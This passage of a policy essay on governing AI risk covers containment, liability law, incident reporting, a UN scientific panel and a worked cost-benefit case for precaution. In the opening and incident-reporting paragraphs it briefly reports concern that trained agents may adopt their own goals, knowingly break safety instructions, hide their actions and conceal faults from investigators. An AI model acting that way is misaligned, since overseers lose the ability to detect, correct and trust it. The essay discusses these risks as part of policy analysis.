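AI is contained mainly because companies choose to contain it, as when OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. Containment can also fail during testing, before release. The UN panel concluded that the obvious lesson of the Hugging Face incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Stronger containment during tests will help with careless agents, but less with agents that look for gaps in it.

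Liability law is adapting to AI slowly. From December 2026 a revised EU directive will treat software as a product, so victims will no longer have to prove negligence to claim for injury or damaged property. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Even if they were liable, no company could pay for a catastrophe, and insurers are cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced wording that lets them exclude claims arising from generative AI.

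The experts surveyed for MIT saw a similar gap. They gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks, but thought users and the general public were the most exposed to them. This is normal for dangerous technologies. Airline passengers, for example, don't maintain the aircraft they fly in. In aviation, however, mandatory standards and liability give the responsible companies a strong reason to be careful. MIT describes comparable mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent".

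Incident reporting has made more progress. EU law and a Californian law in force since January 2026 require the largest developers to report serious incidents. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, points out that people in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage danger through such reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection. She also warns that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents. Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent may be able to conceal a fault from investigators.

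Voluntary codes are the first Cassandra measure. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that more than 40 frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines exist worldwide, and that hardly anyone tests whether they work. Kusche notes that critics see company ethics as an attempt to avoid regulation. Ethical guidelines can't replace law because nobody can enforce them. European car makers broke their promise on emissions, which is a warning against relying on voluntary codes.

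Public participation remains experimental. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. The participants influenced how the model answered, but not the decision whether to release it. Klinke and Renn wanted citizens to take part in licensing, but licensing mostly doesn't exist for frontier AI.

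The largest gap is the lack of substitutes, which come first among the Pandora strategies. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the UN panel's second brief, reports that specialized AI applications already have documented benefits in health and agriculture. For a single task, such a system is a real substitute, because a program that only recognizes plant diseases can't attack a bank. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, but it has not yet produced anything that could replace the leading models.

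General-purpose AI is hard to replace because customers pay for its generality, which is also the source of much of the danger. Governments agreed to phase down CFCs partly because chemical companies could sell substitutes. AI companies have no comparable substitute, so they have much more to lose from a restriction.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN now has a body for AI that does part of the work the Council intended for its risk panel in 1998. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve for three years. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, they are independent of any government, institution or company.

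The panel mainly produces knowledge. It published a *Preliminary Report* in July 2026 and will deliver its next report for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. In between, it issues short briefs on urgent subjects, such as one on the Hugging Face incident in September. It has no power to set safety margins or inspect a company.

Co-chair Maria Ressa said that the panel included only findings with broad scientific support, The National reported. This makes the report hard to dismiss, but it also makes the panel slow to warn of new risks. The Council wanted its panel to cover risks that scientists could only begin to identify, and such risks never have broad support at first. The panel itself warns in its report that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. The September brief is a sensible response, because it appeared about two months after the break-in and separated what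 had happened from what might happen with more capable agents.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a common framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the summit's aims included comparable assessments and shared lessons from serious incidents. These measures would supply much of the international procedure for evaluating risks that the Council had in mind.

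The plan is at an early stage. The organizers had not intended to negotiate formal rules at the summit, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports a more forceful idea from French President Emmanuel Macron. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. Such a rule could change what companies do even if some governments refused to join.

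### The line at 2.5 per cent

A small calculation shows how much depends on the choice between Pythia and Medusa. Suppose that a precaution, such as a year of extra testing, costs society 2 units and averts 80 per cent of a possible loss of 100 units. All these numbers are invented. If p is the probability of the loss without the precaution, the precaution pays when:

p × 0.8 × 100 > 2

p > 2.5%

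| Probability of the loss | Average loss averted | Gain after paying for the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| 2.5% | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 8 | 6 |

An official who treats a Pythia risk as Medusa holds meetings to reassure people and skips the precaution, which in this example makes sense only if the probability is below 2.5 per cent. If she treats a Medusa risk as Pythia, she pays for the precaution and so acts as though the probability were above 2.5 per cent. Experts could show her that this was a mistake, but nobody can establish whether the probability of a Pythia risk is above or below that figure, because the class exists for probabilities that nobody can estimate reliably. Choosing the wrong class therefore amounts to assuming an answer to the question in dispute, which is how likely the harm is.

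The probability above which the precaution is worthwhile is also uncertain, because the possible damage of a Pythia risk is unknown. If the loss were 1,000 units, that threshold would be 0.25 per cent. If the loss were 100 units but the precaution cost 10, it would be 12.5 per cent. More research on the probability alone might therefore not settle whether to take the precaution.

The official can still make a decision without working out who is right. Suppose that she takes two groups of experts seriously, one of which puts the probability at 10 per cent and the other at 0.5 per cent. If w is the chance that she gives the first group of being right, the original precaution pays when:

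0.10w + 0.005(1 − w) > 0.025

w > 21%

On a Bayesian approach, the official should pay if she thinks the worried experts have more than about a one in five chance of being right. Klinke and Renn would object that this chance, w, is also a guess, and they would not let the calculation alone decide. But it at least shows her critics what she has assumed.

### Precaution by default

When nobody can say which side of the line a risk lies on, a government needs some default. The main argument for precaution is that a government can lift an unnecessary restriction once it learns more, but may be unable to undo a loss of control or recall a published model. Companies also have too little reason to be careful on their own. According to MIT, any developer that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to competitors, while the benefit goes to everyone. Renn and colleagues also point out that versions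 of the precautionary principle are already part of national, European and international law.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues against strict precaution because doing nothing also carries risks, so a rule against taking serious risks can forbid every option. If better AI would help researchers find a cure a year earlier, more people would die if it were delayed by a year, and those deaths should count against the precaution. Precaution may also avert less than its supporters hope. If only the most careful developers slow down, the others catch up, and the measure might avert 20 per cent of the loss instead of 80. If it cost 2 units and the possible loss were 100, it would then be worthwhile only if the probability of that loss were above 10 per cent. Strict licensing could also leave the technology in the hands of the few companies able to afford it, and Guterres already warns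 of a huge transfer of power to a small number of companies and people.

These objections are strong against an immediate worldwide halt, which would be very expensive if the danger proved small. They are much weaker against incident reports, secure testing and outside checks before release. If such measures cost 0.05 units and averted only a tenth of the loss, they would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.5 per cent. Many researchers who reject a halt put the probability higher than that, although their estimates do not refer to exactly the same outcome as the invented loss.

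A default also needs a condition for ending it. The statement that Hinton and Bengio signed would keep the ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety, but the surveys suggest that a determined minority could withhold that consensus for decades. A restriction that expires after two years unless parliament renews it would avoid this problem. The government would have to explain regularly what it had learned and why the restriction's benefits still outweighed its drawbacks.
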